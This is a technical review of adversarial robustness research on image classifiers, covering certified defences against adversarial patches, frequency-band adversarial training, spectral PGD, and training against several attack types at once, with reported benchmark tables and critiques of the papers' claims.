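All these results depend on how well the attacker searches. A certified defence instead proves, for a given image, that no patch of the allowed size can change the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) introduced the first such defence. Rao and colleagues judged its guarantees too weak for most practical uses, even for 2×2-pixel patches.

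Later defences limit how much of the computation a patch can affect. In a typical deep network, each internal feature eventually depends on most of the image, so a patch can disturb all of them. A network with small receptive fields computes each feature from a small square of pixels. If the squares are $r$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels, a patch of width $p$ overlaps at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

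of them in each direction. With 17-pixel squares every 8 pixels, a 32-pixel patch affects at most 36 of the 676 features for an ImageNet picture. PatchGuard removes the group of neighbouring features with the strongest evidence for a class before adding up the rest, so a few corrupted features can't dominate the result.

In derandomised smoothing, a network classifies the image many times, seeing only a narrow vertical strip each time, and the class with the most votes wins. If there are 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 50 of them. In the worst case, the patch moves 50 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. In both approaches, the network is less accurate because it sees only small pieces of the image.

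*PatchCleanser* (2021) keeps an ordinary classifier and covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one completely hides any allowed patch, wherever it is. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as $p+s-1$ for a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks $s$ pixels apart. For a 32-pixel patch in an ImageNet picture, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough.

The defence first classifies the image with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each masked image with a minority answer and adds each possible second mask in turn. If one of these images keeps its minority answer under every second mask, the defence returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

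The proof requires the classifier to give the correct label $y$ to the clean image $x$ under every pair of masks:

$$f(x \odot M_1 \odot M_2) = y \quad \text{for all } M_1, M_2$$

Now suppose an attacker adds a patch. One of the masks hides it completely, leaving the same image as masking the clean one, so the classifier predicts $y$. The first-round predictions therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. A wrong minority prediction can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores $y$. A correct minority prediction does survive, because the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask is placed. None of this depends on what the patch contains.

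Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, compare several certified defences on ImageNet:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet (small receptive fields) | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
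| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy was within about one point of the undefended transformer's 84.8%.

Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure, 75.5% for a 2% patch, for their own defence, CertMask. It uses one round of masks, with exactly $k$ masks covering any patch. When the predicted labels disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority class if no class does. This rule seems able to fail even when all $k$ masks that hide the patch lead to the correct label. If exactly one other mask also leads to the correct label and the rest all lead to the same wrong one, the correct label appears $k+1$ times, and the defence returns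 the wrong majority label. Unless the certificate rules out such cases, the 75.5% isn't a guarantee comparable to PatchCleanser's.

### What the certificates assume

A certificate holds only for patches up to the size that the defender planned for, and most defences also assume a single patch. To cover two patches, a PatchCleanser-type defence has to give the right answer under every combination of four masks. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, certified 53.4% of ImageNet images against one 32-pixel patch, but only 15.6% met the four-mask condition. With 16-pixel patches, the figures were 63.5% and 38.7%. PatchCURE couldn't certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

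Defences without a certificate can have higher measured accuracy against several patches. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) give a vision transformer a filter that suppresses corrupted regions, and report 46.3% accuracy on ImageNet under four patches, each covering 1% of the image.

The usual certificate also starts from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive one that already contains a patch. If the patch fools the underlying classifier, the label for a copy with the patch masked differs from the label for the full image, so the check for agreement fails. PatchCURE may still recover the right label, but it can't certify it. MRCert handles this case by checking combinations of up to four masks. In tests on 500 images with patches, MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1% of those on which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the classifier and 24.8% of those on which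 a 32-pixel patch had, while PatchCURE certified none.

Some defences guarantee only a warning when a patch might have changed the answer. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that such systems often have to fall back on another way of deciding.

Masking works whatever the patch contains, so the certificate covers smooth, low-frequency patches as well as noisy ones, provided that every changed pixel lies within the allowed area. It doesn't cover a blob that fades out beyond that area. It also doesn't cover a tint or a wave across the whole picture, because any mask that removed the perturbation would also remove the image.

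## Does training on band-limited perturbations close the gap?

Training classifiers on patches protected them from patches much better than L-infinity training did. Similarly, a network trained on perturbations from one frequency band learns to resist attacks in that band, at least when they are no larger than those used in training. It is less clear whether such training would help against much larger disturbances, such as fog. Most other frequency-based defences do not restrict training perturbations to particular bands, and their developers tested them mainly on L-infinity attacks.

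### Restricting the inner search

Maiya and colleagues keep the min-max objective of adversarial training but allow the attacker only one band:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta_f\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta_f, y)\right]$$

Here $\delta_f$ is a perturbation restricted to band $f$, which the training algorithm finds with a masked version of PGD. The rest of adversarial training stays the same.

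If the optimisation worked perfectly, band-limited training would protect the training images against perturbations in the chosen band at least as well as ordinary adversarial training does. The network would only have to withstand perturbations in that band, without also having to withstand those in every other band.

The disadvantage is that the objective doesn't penalize sensitivity in the other bands. By the earlier first-order argument, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images now adds a penalty of $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_{q;V}$, which depends only on the part of the gradient in the band $V$. Suppose the gradient has length 10 and its low-frequency part has length 3. Cutting the low-frequency part to 1 makes the network a third as sensitive to small low-frequency perturbations. But if the rest of the gradient stays the same, its total length is still about 9.6, so an unrestricted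 L2 attack works almost as well as before.

Even protecting every band separately wouldn't be enough. Suppose the gradient has the same length $c$ in each of four bands. An L2 attack with budget $\epsilon$ in one band raises the loss by about $\epsilon c$. An attack with length $\epsilon/2$ in each band also has total length $\epsilon$, but it raises the loss by about $2\epsilon c$. A network that only just withstands each single-band attack may therefore fail against the combined one.

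### Four bands and 64 frequencies

Maiya and colleagues trained four networks on each of CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, each on perturbations from a different quarter of the frequency spectrum, and attacked every network in all four quarters. They then trained another 64 networks per dataset, each on perturbations at a different single frequency, and attacked each network at all 64 frequencies. They used the same perturbation budgets as in their other experiments.

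Networks did well against attacks in the same band or at the same frequency used in training, including at low frequencies on all three datasets. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained on low frequencies withstood a narrower range.

One possible explanation is that the training changes which differences between images a network uses. Low-frequency perturbations make coarse information less reliable, so the network may rely more on fine detail, where differences between classes are small and easy for an attacker to erase. High-frequency perturbations would make it rely more on coarse differences, which are often too large to erase. Maiya and colleagues don't test this explanation.

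Leakage from the sign step is a less likely cause. In a row of eight pixels, taking the signs of the lowest non-constant cosine pattern moves about 3% of its energy to the highest pattern, and the same share moves to the lowest when the signs are taken of the highest. Because the leakage is equal in both directions, it doesn't explain why high-frequency training protects against a wider range of frequencies.

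These experiments compare band-trained networks with one another. Showing that low-frequency training closes the gap would also require comparing it with ordinary adversarial training under the same low-frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues draw no conclusion about that comparison.

### Low-frequency training and fog

Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency perturbations are inherently hard to defend against or are rarely sampled in adversarial training. For small perturbations, the band experiments favour the second explanation, since networks trained on low-frequency attacks learned to resist them.

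Maiya and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim, which they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't make a network robust at those frequencies. They note that Yin and colleagues had not used adversarial perturbations. But the two papers' results conflict less than this suggests. Training on random fog-like noise had made Yin and colleagues' network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but had not improved its accuracy on fog itself.

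Maiya and colleagues tested their networks on band-limited attacks but not on fog, so their results don't show whether band-limited adversarial training would help against fog even though training on noise did not. One reason for doubt is that even the mildest benchmark fog has a larger average L2 norm than any CIFAR-10 perturbation within the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Training on low-frequency attacks with a larger budget would include more fog-sized perturbations, but it might also lower accuracy on clean images.

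### Dividing the budget between bands

Instead of choosing one band, a training algorithm can use all of them with different weights. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into $K=4$ bands and built each perturbation from weighted contributions:

$$\delta = \sum_i \eta_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)_i, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\epsilon}{K-i}$$

For four bands numbered from 0 to 3, the weights are $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/3$, $\epsilon/2$ and $\epsilon$. One network was trained with the largest weight on low frequencies and another with the largest weight on high frequencies, both using "free" adversarial training.

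The network trained mainly on low-frequency perturbations was more robust and behaved most like one given standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was lower. Training mainly on high-frequency ones gave better clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

A separate experiment may explain this difference between datasets. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed frequencies from training images, trained networks on them without attacks, and then tested the networks on normal images. Removing 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. ImageNet networks seem to depend much more on low frequencies, so perturbing those frequencies in training would reduce their clean accuracy more.

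Maiya and colleagues conclude that a robust model needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most. The unequal weights are weak evidence for this, because even the least favoured band kept a quarter of the largest weight. Their next experiment could make one side of the spectrum count for much less. It used a single weight $\lambda$ to balance the lower and upper halves of the spectrum in each PGD step:

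$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\mathrm{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_{\mathrm{high}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $g_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the gradient restricted to the low- and high-frequency halves. They trained ten networks per dataset with different values of $\lambda$. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, increasing the weight on low frequencies raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, although robust accuracy on ImageNet fell sharply at $\lambda = 0.9$. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

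Maiya and colleagues attribute the fall on CIFAR-10 to the importance of high frequencies in that dataset. For ImageNet, they point out that the important frequencies extend into the middle of the spectrum, part of which this split counts as high. These falls show that focusing training on the most important frequencies can make the network less robust if the others get too little weight.

The weight also changes the step size. A pixel value moves by $\alpha$ where the low- and high-frequency signs agree but by only $|2\lambda-1|\alpha$ where they disagree, so steps are smallest around $\lambda=0.5$. This could weaken training there, but it affects $\lambda=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.8$ equally, so it can't explain why robustness rose with $\lambda$ on the larger images.

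Favouring low frequencies gave the most robust networks, even though training on middle or high frequencies protects against a wider range. An unrestricted attacker can concentrate on the frequencies where a network is weakest, so resisting many frequencies doesn't help much if the network is still weak at the ones that matter most. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, those are the low and middle frequencies.

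### Spectral PGD

Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, also train on perturbations computed in the frequency domain, but don't restrict them to a band. Their method, spectral PGD, converts the image to DCT coefficients, changes the coefficients in the direction that raises the loss, converts the image back and projects it onto the usual L-infinity ball. They aimed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by finding strong perturbations in fewer steps.

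They prove that the frequency transform makes no difference. If $z$ holds the DCT coefficients and $A$ is the inverse DCT, the image is $x=Az$, and by the chain rule $\nabla_z L = A^T\nabla_x L$. Converting a step of size $\alpha$ back to pixels gives

$$A\left(\alpha\nabla_z L\right) = \alpha AA^T\nabla_x L = \alpha\nabla_x L$$

because $A$ is orthogonal. Spectral PGD is therefore ordinary PGD without the sign function, and an algorithm can run it without any DCT.

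Omitting the sign function changes how far each pixel moves. The researchers chose a step size of 75 million because the gradients are tiny when pixel values run from 0 to 255. In the first step, a gradient of about one ten-millionth moves a pixel value by the full 8/255, and smaller gradients produce proportionally smaller changes. Sign-based PGD moves pixels with large and small gradients by the same amount. Against Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, one step of spectral PGD reduced accuracy to 57%, compared with 63% for PGD with a step of 8/255 and 80% with a step of 2/255. After 20 steps, all three attacks had reduced accuracy to about 46%.

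Wang and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with both methods. The test attacks in this table used 20 steps.

| Training attack | Training steps | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Spectral PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Spectral PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | 87.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Spectral PGD | 10 | 87.6% | 49.5% | 49.6% | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| PGD | 5 | 88.5% | 45.0% | 44.7% | 18.4% | 15.1% |
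| Spectral PGD | 5 | 87.8% | 48.9% | 49.1% | 17.3% | 14.1% |

Training with spectral PGD improved robust accuracy at the training budget by 2 to 4 percentage points, and halving the number of steps reduced that accuracy only slightly. At 16/255, the network trained with ten steps of ordinary PGD did much better under the PGD attack, with 28.9% accuracy. But spectral PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 15.2%, so the PGD attack missed adversarial examples and the 28.9% overstates the network's robustness.

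All of these tests used L-infinity attacks over the full spectrum. They show that following the gradient more closely helps, but not that training on particular frequencies does. Wang and colleagues also found both low and high frequencies in the gradient for a sample image, and warned that removing either range might fix only some weaknesses.

### Changing the frequencies inside a network

Other defences leave the training attack unchanged and change how the network processes frequencies. Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), designed a module that reduces fine detail in the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers its layers pass on. They placed copies of it near the ends of the network's main stages, where they had found high frequencies accumulate.

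The module applies a low-pass filter to a feature map $x$ to obtain a smooth version $\hat{x}$, and then outputs

$$\alpha\hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat{x})$$

The network learns a weight $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. At 0.5 the smooth part and the detail part have equal weight, and at 0.75 the smooth part has three times the weight of the detail. In one trained network, the average weight rose from 0.69 in the first stage to 0.77 in the third, so the later stage suppressed detail more strongly. The filter's cutoff also falls during training, so more detail gets through early on. Filtering features this way preserves more information than filtering the input image, because detail can still pass through at reduced strength.

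*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* takes the opposite view, that the preference for low frequencies after adversarial training is a weakness because networks then neglect useful detail. It adds a module after the first convolutional layer that uses a high-pass filter to divide attention between high- and low-frequency features. A small three-layer network then adjusts the high-frequency features before they are recombined with the low-frequency ones. To stop the network from ignoring detail, an extra loss term penalises departures from a chosen ratio of high- to low-frequency attention.

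Huang and colleagues add a different term, called spectral alignment regularisation, to the adversarial training loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\mathcal{F}(f(x_i)) - \mathcal{F}(f(x_i+\delta_i))\right\|_1$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $f$ is the network's output and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. The penalty pushes the network towards similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of the same image. A second version of the penalty computes the clean outputs with a copy of the network whose parameters are averages from earlier in training, to avoid pulling the clean outputs towards the worse outputs for attacked images.

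The transform in this penalty is applied to the list of class scores, not to the image, so a "high frequency" means that scores alternate from one class to the next. Listing the classes in a different order would change the spectrum without changing any image. If the penalty used the L2 distance, the transform would only rescale it, because the transform preserves L2 length up to a constant. The transform does make a difference with the L1 distance, but that difference has no obvious connection to band-limited perturbations of the image.

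### The size of the gains

All three methods improve L-infinity robustness. The next table gives the reported accuracies for WideResNet-34-10, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. "Before" means ordinary PGD training.

| Added method | Clean, before | Clean, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing high-frequency features (Bu and colleagues) | 85.3% | 86.0% | 51.4% | 51.9% |
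| Adjusting high-frequency features (*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*) | 85.2% | 85.9% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
| Spectral alignment (Huang and colleagues) | 84.6% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Spectral alignment with averaged parameters | 84.6% | 84.9% | 51.4% | 54.4% |

Bu and colleagues found larger gains in some other tests. Their module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.4% to 25.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 47.4% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10, although clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by two points. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* reports a gain from 54.7% to 57.6% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

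Small differences between papers are weak evidence. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* lists 52.9% for Bu and colleagues' module in the table's setting, a full point above their own figure. That difference is more than twice the gain they report there. Testing with PGD alone can also overstate a method's benefit. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, spectral alignment raised accuracy by 3.7 points under 20-step PGD but by only 1.8 under AutoAttack.

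Two of the methods push networks in opposite directions, yet both improved robustness, so it is hard to attribute either gain to a better balance of frequencies. Each module also changes the architecture, and the extra layers in the recalibration module might help for other reasons.

*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* also uses the labels "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" loosely. Its module multiplies the original feature map by an attention map, so the "high-frequency" features can still contain coarse patterns. In one test, networks that used only the "high-frequency" features or only the "low-frequency" ones had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (46.3% and 46.1%). The default target for high-frequency attention is a tenth of the low-frequency attention. Raising this target generally lowered robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training.

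### Tests with frequency-based and structured attacks

Huang and colleagues tested spectral alignment against attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and no frequency restriction. They conclude that it improves robustness to "frequency-varying perturbations", but these tests can't show whether robustness improved in every band or only in some.

Bu and colleagues tested different frequency ranges by filtering the higher frequencies out of random noise. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors from noise that contained high frequencies, and adding the module reduced them further. For very low-frequency noise, neither improved much on ordinary training.

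The low-frequency result is less informative than it appears, because the noise formula filters the noise without restoring its original strength. A mask that keeps one sixty-fourth of the coefficients reduces the L2 norm of random noise to about one eighth of its original value, so very low-frequency noise may have been too weak to cause many errors in any of the networks. A fair comparison would rescale the noise after filtering, and a stricter one would optimise it against each network.

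*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* tested the recalibration module against one frequency-based attack, the spectrum simulation attack. This attack uses Fourier transforms to create perturbations that transfer between models, but it doesn't limit them to a particular frequency band. The module raised accuracy under the attack by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Its gains against transferred PGD perturbations were similar, at 0.5 to 1.3 points, so there is no sign that it protects especially well against frequency-based attacks.

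The accuracies under the spectrum simulation attack are more surprising than the gains. WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary adversarial training scored between 44% and 49%, compared with 65% to 70% under transferred PGD perturbations and 51.7% under AutoAttack with direct access to its gradients. If the networks and images were the same in the spectrum simulation and AutoAttack tests, the transferred spectrum simulation perturbations caused errors on some images where AutoAttack failed.

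Recent work has tested adversarially trained networks on a wider range of structured attacks, though without band-limited training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) compares networks trained on L2, L-infinity and StAdv attacks. The network trained on StAdv warps kept 70% accuracy under elastic warps, compared with 64% for the L-infinity network. Under Gabor noise, however, it kept only 37%, compared with 73% for the L-infinity network. Like training on a narrow band, training on one structured attack helped against a closely related attack but gave much less protection from a different one.

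Other recent defences also use frequency. *Trans-defense* (2025) trains a network to remove perturbations using both pixels and wavelets, which separate coarse and fine detail at each position. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) uses frequency analysis to defend against adversarial patches and textures, and Xie and colleagues use it against several kinds of attack at once.

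Kouni and colleagues suggest using their Gabor-based attack to test defences that take frequency structure into account. It would usefully complement masked attacks because its perturbations combine frequency with position. To test band-limited training fairly, though, researchers would need to compare it with ordinary adversarial training using the same network and perturbations of equal size, both inside and outside the trained band.

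## Does training against several kinds of attack at once work?

Training on one structured attack protects mainly against similar attacks, so the obvious next step is to train on several. A network trained on several attacks withstands a mixture of them better than a network trained on only one, but it is usually worse against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. Nobody can list every attack in advance, so some methods also try to protect against attacks absent from training.

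### Worst case and average

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of training against $n$ attacks with perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$:

$$\text{worst case: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right] \qquad \text{average: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

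The worst-case and average methods both run every attack on every image. If a warp gives a loss of 3 and pixel noise gives a loss of 1, the worst-case method trains on the warp alone, while the average method trains on both. The worst-case method corresponds to union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, and the average method corresponds to average accuracy, the mean over attacks. A model that scores 80% against one attack and 0% against another has an average accuracy of 40% but a union accuracy of 0%.

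Tramèr and Boneh prove that some pairs of attacks are impossible to resist together. In their example, one strong feature is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Many weak, noisy features average $\eta$ for class A and $-\eta$ for class B, where $\eta$ is small. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can make all the weak features look like those of the other class while barely changing the strong one. An L1 attacker, whose budget limits the total size of all changes, can reverse the strong feature with a budget of 2.

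The strong feature is usually −1 and the weak ones average $\eta$ both in class A images after the L1 attack and in class B images after the L-infinity attack. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The same argument would apply to two frequency bands if an attacker in each band could make all the information in that band look like the other class.

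Results on real images are less extreme. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh combined L-infinity attacks (budget 4/255) with L1 attacks in one experiment and with small rotations and shifts in another. The table gives union accuracy.

| Training | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotations or shifts |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average | 59.4% | 65.2% |
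| Both, worst case | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Joint training clearly helped, but it involved a trade-off. Separate networks scored 71.0% against L-infinity attacks and 66.2% against L1 attacks, so without that trade-off one network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%.

Resisting two attacks separately also doesn't guarantee resistance to a mixture of them. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with weaker pixel noise lowered the worst-case network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L1 and L-infinity noise lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The smaller drop is expected if the network is nearly linear close to the data.

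Running every attack on every image takes a lot of computation, so Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, pick one attack at random for each batch. Their method, MNG, also trains a second network to generate helpful noise, and penalises the classifier when its outputs differ between clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) focus on L1 and L-infinity, the two norms they expect to conflict most. When the network still classifies an image correctly under one attack, they train its output under the other attack to be closer to that correct output. Their ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 44.6% on CIFAR-10 against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. Both methods were designed for L-p attacks, not for colour changes or warps.

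*Auto-ART* (2026) reviews results from MultiRobustBench, which tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Even where average accuracy had improved, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. This result depends partly on which strengths the benchmark includes, since a strong enough attack defeats any model. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from multi-attack training, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles as still limited.

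### Training on everything that looks the same

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the list of attacks with a single set, which contains every image that looks almost the same as the original. They measure visual difference with LPIPS. If $\phi(x)$ holds the normalised network activations that LPIPS compares, perceptual adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

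Measuring perturbations by LPIPS distance avoids a problem with L-p balls. Noise, warps and colour changes that are about equally visible can have very different L-p norms, so a ball containing all of them would be too large to train on. Their LPIPS distances are much more alike. In a study with human viewers, the average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

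Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them with five attacks: L-infinity, L2, JPEG, StAdv warps and ReColor colour changes.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | Union of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
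| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training had by far the highest union accuracy, although it used none of the five attacks. Most of its advantage over L2 training came from warps and colour changes. L2 training did slightly better against JPEG, the attack defined by frequency.

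Perceptual training had a smaller advantage over the stronger forms of joint training, which Laidlaw and colleagues could run only on CIFAR-10. Worst-case training on all four test attacks gave a union accuracy of 21.4% and a clean accuracy of 84.0%. One version of perceptual training gave 21.9% and 82.4%, in a quarter of the training time. Another raised union accuracy to 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

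These networks were still vulnerable to the LPIPS-limited attack LPA, which reduced the most robust ImageNet-100 network to 2.4% accuracy. Many small perturbations that the five attacks miss can therefore still fool it. Perceptual training also isn't designed to protect against clearly visible changes, such as patches.

### Penalising variation

The five attacks were new to these networks, but Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS set used for training contains a large portion of the perturbations used in the tests. They study the harder case in which the attacker's set $T$ is strictly larger than the training set $S$.

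Let $h(x)$ be the network's features, for which most of their experiments use the output scores. The variation over a set is the largest difference an attacker can create between the features of two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

$$\mathcal{V}(h,S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\right]$$

Dai and colleagues prove that moving from $S$ to $T$ increases the worst-case loss by at most a constant times the variation over $T$. The defender doesn't know $T$, but low variation over $S$ helps if it limits the variation over $T$. For a linear output with weights $w$, the variation over an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker confined to a frequency band with a budget of $6\epsilon$ can produce at most six times that variation. Halving the variation over $S$ in training therefore halves this limit, though the actual variation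 in the band may be much lower.

Their training method adds $\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$ to the adversarial loss for each image. The next table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. "Training attack" means an L-infinity attack of 8/255 or an L2 attack of 0.5. The StAdv column counts only images that withstand both StAdv and the training attack, and the last column counts only those that also withstand ReColor and larger L-p attacks.

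| Training | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L-infinity with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty greatly improved resistance to warps, which training had not included, but union accuracy remained low. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy by about ten points with L-infinity training and three with L2 training.

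Adding the penalty to perceptual training gave a better balance between clean and union accuracy. With a small LPIPS budget, clean accuracy was 85.1% and union accuracy over L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks was 24.9%. Both were slightly higher than with worst-case joint training, which used all four attacks. Dai and colleagues caution that their bounds can be very loose and that low variation over $S$ may not limit variation over $T$ in a neural network.

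### The conflict between colour and pixel attacks

Xie and colleagues argue that joint training with known attacks by combining their losses works poorly when the attacks are as different as pixel noise and colour changes, because each requires a different input gradient $g$. Their argument builds on the earlier first-order estimates, where $\|g\|_q$ measures sensitivity to L-p attacks and $V_c$ is the subspace of small colour changes. To first order, a network is insensitive to those colour changes if $g$ is perpendicular to $V_c$.

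Their theorem has three assumptions. The loss must be smooth enough for a linear approximation. The gradient must also respond to some direction $u$ that matters for the task, with $g\cdot u\ge C$ for a required margin $C>0$. Finally, $u$ must lie partly inside the colour subspace and partly outside it. The smallest gradients that meet the margin then satisfy

$$\min_g\|g\|_q=\frac{C}{\|u\|_p}, \qquad \min_{g\perp V_c}\|g\|_q\ge\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}_p(u,V_c)}$$

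where $\mathrm{dist}_p(u,V_c)$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest point of the subspace. That distance is shorter than $u$ itself, so complete insensitivity to colour requires a longer gradient, which makes the network more sensitive to L-p attacks.

In a two-dimensional example with L2 norms, suppose the horizontal axis is the colour direction, $u=(3,4)$ and $C=5$. The shortest gradient that meets the margin is $(0.6, 0.8)$, with length 1. A colour-insensitive gradient has no horizontal part, so the shortest one that meets the margin is $(0, 1.25)$, which is 25% longer.

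If a share $c$ of the squared length of $u$ lies in the colour subspace, the minimum L2 length grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c}$. This is an increase of 5% when $c = 0.1$ and 41% when $c = 0.5$. The theorem holds for any $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the conflict it establishes could be tiny.

One network can still do reasonably well against two attacks that conflict. Suppose that in the example the pixel attacker has budget $\epsilon$ and the colour attacker has $6\epsilon$. With the shortest gradient, the pixel attack raises the loss by $\epsilon$ and the colour attack raises it by $3.6\epsilon$. With the colour-insensitive gradient, the increases are $1.25\epsilon$ and zero. The network becomes modestly less robust to the pixel attack, but the worst-case increase falls from $3.6\epsilon$ to $1.25\epsilon$.

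Some experiments suggest that the conflict is mild for limited colour changes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks, and it scored 54.5% against ReColor, not far below the 65.0% of a network trained on ReColor. But ReColor limits how much colours can change, and other colour attacks allow larger changes.

### Choosing an expert by frequency

Xie and colleagues propose TaFD, a defence that tries to identify the type of attack and process the image accordingly. Tramèr and Boneh had noted a simple version of this idea. Their rotated images had black corners, so a system could send images with black corners to a network trained on rotations and the rest to one trained on L-infinity attacks. This would give the best average accuracy, but not necessarily the best worst-case accuracy.

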